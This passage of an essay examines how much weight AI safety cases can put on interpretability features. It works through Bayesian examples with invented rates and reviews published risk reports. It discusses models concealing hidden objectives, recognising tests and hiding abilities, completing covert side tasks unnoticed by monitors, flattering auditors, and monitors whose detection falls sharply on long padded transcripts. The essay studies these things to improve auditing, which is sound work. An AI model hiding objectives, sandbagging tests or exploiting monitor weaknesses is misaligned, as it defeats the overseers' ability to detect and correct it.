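Almost every failure weakens the claim that a concept is absent from the model. The concept may be missing from the dictionary, spread over several features, given a label that nobody would search for, active just below the threshold, or left in the reconstruction error. These errors all make the model look safer than it is, so combining many readings doesn't cancel them out.

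Intervening on a feature to test a causal claim can mislead. An effect may come from general damage to the model, while a lack of effect may mean only that other features carry the same information. Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by leaving the feature's label out of the claim. "Suppressing this direction raised misconduct from 0% to 8%" is true whatever the direction represents, and it may be enough to show that the model's good behaviour was fragile. To claim that the model behaved well because it recognised a test, developers would also need to show that the label is right.

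### How much a flag or a silence is worth

The following example uses invented numbers to compare a flag with a silence. An auditor has a transcript and, before looking at any features, puts the chance that it contains concealed misconduct at 10%. If the misconduct is there, the features reveal it only if

- the dictionary contains a suitable feature (chance 0.6),
- the auditor picks that feature (0.8), and
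- the feature crosses its threshold on this transcript (0.7).

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of detection is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336. On a transcript without misconduct, the features raise a false alarm 1% of the time. Among 10,000 such transcripts, the auditor can expect these results:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 336 | 664 | 1,000 |
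| No misconduct | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 426 | 9,574 | 10,000 |

When the features fire, the chance of misconduct is 336 ÷ 426, or about 79%. When they don't, it is 664 ÷ 9,574, or about 7%. Firing is therefore good evidence of misconduct, but not firing is very weak evidence of innocence.

In general, if p is the prior chance of misconduct, d the chance of detection and f the false-alarm rate, then

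chance after a flag = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

chance after a silence = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

A silence would lower the chance from 10% to 1% only if d were about 0.91. If the three steps were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

Changing the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the value of a flag and almost none on the value of a silence:

| False-alarm rate | Chance of misconduct after a flag | After a silence |
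|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 79% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 43% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 27% | 7.6% |

A long list of features can greatly reduce this advantage. In the earlier example of 50 features, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 39% of ordinary transcripts set off at least one feature. If chance alarms are just as common on transcripts with misconduct, a flag from at least one feature raises the auditor's estimate from 10% to only about 14%.

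Requiring two features to fire helps an auditor less if the features tend to make the same errors. Features from one dictionary can do this because they respond to the same phrase, or because both mix concepts that happened to appear together in the training text. Suppose the second feature fires on 80% of the transcripts that the first flagged correctly and on 50% of those it flagged wrongly. That leaves about 269 correct flags and 45 false ones, so a transcript with both flags has an 86% chance of containing misconduct, compared with 99% if the features' errors were independent.

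The same problem arises when features do not fire. If three features each had an independent 0.336 chance of detecting the misconduct, and none fired, the auditor's probability of misconduct would fall from 10% to about 3.2%. But there is a 0.4 chance that the dictionary has no suitable feature, in which case all three will miss the misconduct. Even if the auditor always picked a suitable feature when one existed, and it always fired on misconduct, three silent features could lower the probability only to 4.4%.

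More transcripts don't solve this either, because a gap in the dictionary or a wrong choice of feature affects all of them. If ten transcripts either all contain the same misconduct or all lack it, the chance of detecting it can't exceed 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. When none of the ten is flagged, the chance of misconduct is therefore still about 6%. Treating the ten results as independent would wrongly lower it to about 0.2%.

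### What a safety case asks of internal evidence

A developer has to supply an argument that connects the evidence to the claim, a point made in the earlier criticism of safety-case templates. When the evidence comes from features, detection and false-alarm rates are a large part of that argument.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. "No test feature fired, so the model did not recognise the test" is fragile on both counts unless the developer gives outsiders access to the activations and reports how often the feature fails to fire when the model does recognise a test.

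In their May 2026 position paper, they accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model has some capability, or that its bias stays within set limits. They object, as described earlier, to using these tests as proof that a model has no hidden objective. How strong that objection is depends on how reliably a model can conceal such an objective. If concealment always works, a clean test record is no evidence that the objective is absent. If concealment would fail at least once in 30% of test programmes, a clean record lowers a 10% probability of a hidden objective to about 7%, roughly the same reduction as a silence produced in the example.

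Developers argue that concealment is hard. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long written reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Recent Claude models also couldn't reliably keep a password secret in long conversations. Anthropic concludes, with moderate confidence, that a consistently misaligned Mythos Preview would have given itself away.

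Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, identifies a weakness in this argument when discussing Anthropic's August report. The evidence that models are bad at concealment also comes from tests, and a model that was good at concealment might recognise those tests and hide that ability. Evidence from inside the model would be especially valuable because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves in them.

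Seth and Sankarapu's account of what governance demands is open to question, however. California's SB-53, one of their main examples, calls for transparency reports from developers on catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report is meaningful only if developers can show the absence of warning signs for loss of control. They also rely on secondary sources for 17 of the 21 laws and frameworks in their paper. If their reading of the law is wrong, proving absence is still a problem, but regulators may not currently demand such proof.

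The paper's proposed remedy doesn't use SAE features. A developer would make a claim such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with bioweapons", and an independent verifier would reproduce three results inside a secure computing environment:

- a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour,
- an intervention that identifies which components the behaviour depends on, and
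- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the components' role emerged during safety training.

The verifier would set minimum thresholds in advance, including a probe AUC of 0.95, and would publish the outcome even if the results failed to reproduce.

The proposal would be a good discipline for presence and causal claims, but it doesn't cover the absence claims that motivate the paper, such as "the model has no hidden objective". It applies only to behaviour that the verifier can check on held-out examples, and absence claims are hard to put in that form. The results are also less independent than they look, since the probe's direction can reappear in the training comparison. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a reproducible result can still give the wrong explanation. If the pilot fails, they would rather have governments demand narrower claims than standardise weak evidence.

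Weak internal evidence can still add to behavioural evidence. Suppose that behavioural tests have already lowered the chance of misconduct from 10% to 5%. With the detection and false-alarm rates from the example, the chance falls to 3.4% if the features raise no flag and rises to 64% if they do, which would easily justify a closer investigation. A developer who ignored the features because they miss two thirds of cases would lose that warning.

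The calculation assumes that the features and the tests don't miss the same cases. That is plausible for a model that can control what it writes but not what it represents, but less plausible if both methods rely on prompts that never bring out the misconduct, as happened in *AuditBench* with the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers. Seth and Sankarapu would revise their position if behavioural testing routinely caught hidden objectives before release. The success of prompt-writing tools in *AuditBench* is some evidence that it could, but fourteen planted behaviours are not enough to establish that.

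### What published risk reports rely on

No published safety case or risk report clearly rests a claim on SAE features. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview does not, although the company had used features extensively in auditing the model. Its case is that the model is unlikely to attempt serious sabotage, and that monitoring and security would probably limit the damage if it did. The evidence comes mainly from training records, alignment audits, use inside the company, experience with earlier models and tests of covert abilities.

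Internal evidence has a small role. Anthropic writes that it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of work on the internals of recent models, and refers readers to the system cards for details. It gives more attention to what it calls realism steering, in which it suppresses the model's representations of being tested and checks whether behaviour gets worse. Cooperation with harmful instructions increased modestly, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic counts this as some evidence against misalignment that appears only when a situation seems real.

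The directions for that experiment did not come from a dictionary. Anthropic has no direct evidence that realism steering would reliably detect such misalignment, and it didn't use the method in its most realistic audits. The lack of a large effect is therefore a null result from a method whose detection rate is unknown. Anthropic relies more on data from real use inside the company, where the model has no test to recognise.

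Anthropic's other reports follow a similar pattern. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 begins with prior expectations, an alignment assessment and the claim that the model couldn't undermine that assessment. Anthropic redacts parts of some public reports, so readers can't tell whether the full versions use features.

Company policy may eventually give evidence from model internals a larger role. Until February 2026, Anthropic (2026) required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model reached a certain level of research ability. Its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, replaced this requirement with regular risk reports. According to Zvi, one goal the August report lists for when AI can automate AI research is alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability. So far, incidents have mattered more than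 evidence from internals. Anthropic cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

A developer can also design a safety case that needs no claim about hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu discuss control arguments, in which the developer argues that a particular set of safeguards limits the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned. Features could help monitor the model, and missing a harmful action would matter less if other safeguards caught it. But the developer would still have to report how often the features miss such actions.

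### Tests an auditor should report

Each invented number in the example stands for a rate that someone could measure. An auditor who wants to cite features in a safety case should report at least these tests:

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Held-out sensitivity | How often does the feature fire on suitable examples that played no part in choosing it or setting its threshold? |
| Second dictionary | Does the conclusion survive a new training run and a different dictionary size? |
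| Shifted data | Do the error rates hold in other languages, formats and lengths of transcript? |
| Random controls | Would a random dictionary, or a random change of equal size, have given a similar result? |
| Planted behaviours | How often does the whole audit find misconduct that someone put there? |

An auditor who tests sensitivity also needs to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary transcripts, including near misses, because the value of a flag depends heavily on that rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent transcripts with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

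Anthropic's tests of its text monitors show why shifted data matters. These monitors read transcripts and don't use features, but features could be tested the same way. On a set of difficult cases, one monitor caught 90% of the misconduct. With 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each case, it caught 68%. When another 200,000 tokens were added after the case, it caught 5%. Anthropic notes that this last condition is less like its real monitoring, which checks a transcript many times as it grows. An auditor who tested a feature only on short prompts wouldn't know whether its sensitivity also fell on long transcripts.

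A second dictionary helps only to the extent that its gaps differ from the first's. In the example, if two fully independent dictionaries both showed no sign of misconduct, the estimated chance of misconduct would fall from 10% to 4.8%. If both dictionaries lacked the same features or absorbed the same concepts, the second negative result would add no evidence. The auditor should therefore also report how often each dictionary detects known cases that the other misses.

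Random controls have to cover the search for a feature as well as the feature chosen. An auditor who searches 100,000 features for the one that best separates tests from other prompts can shuffle the labels on those prompts and search again. The best score on the shuffled labels shows how well a feature can do by luck. For their atlas, Wu and Che also don't count a feature's activity on a prompt as evidence about the audited model unless it has other support, such as a link to the difference in behaviour or a response to an intervention.

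Planted behaviours test all the steps together. If auditors examine a mixture of altered and ordinary models without knowing which is which, the share of altered models they flag estimates the detection rate, and the share of ordinary models they flag estimates the false-alarm rate. Even a perfect score is weak evidence when the sample is small. Wu and Che's six successes in six runs were not independent, because each model supplied three of them, and even six independent successes would show only that the success rate is above about 61%, with 95% confidence.

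Wu and Che also intervened on the planted objectives while the models were running. The interventions eliminated the planted behaviour for all three objectives in both models and left matched controls unaffected, which is stronger evidence than the ranking alone. But planted objectives may be unusually easy to isolate, and features may be less reliable when a model or a person tries to defeat the audit.

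Anthropic has run four exercises of this kind on its whole auditing process. In one of them, a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to undermine the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Two harmless models are far too few to measure the false-alarm rate, which could still be as high as 78%. The most recent exercise used a model that put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, although Anthropic's monitoring detected it. Anthropic takes this as confirmation that its audits can miss behaviour that their inputs rarely or never trigger.
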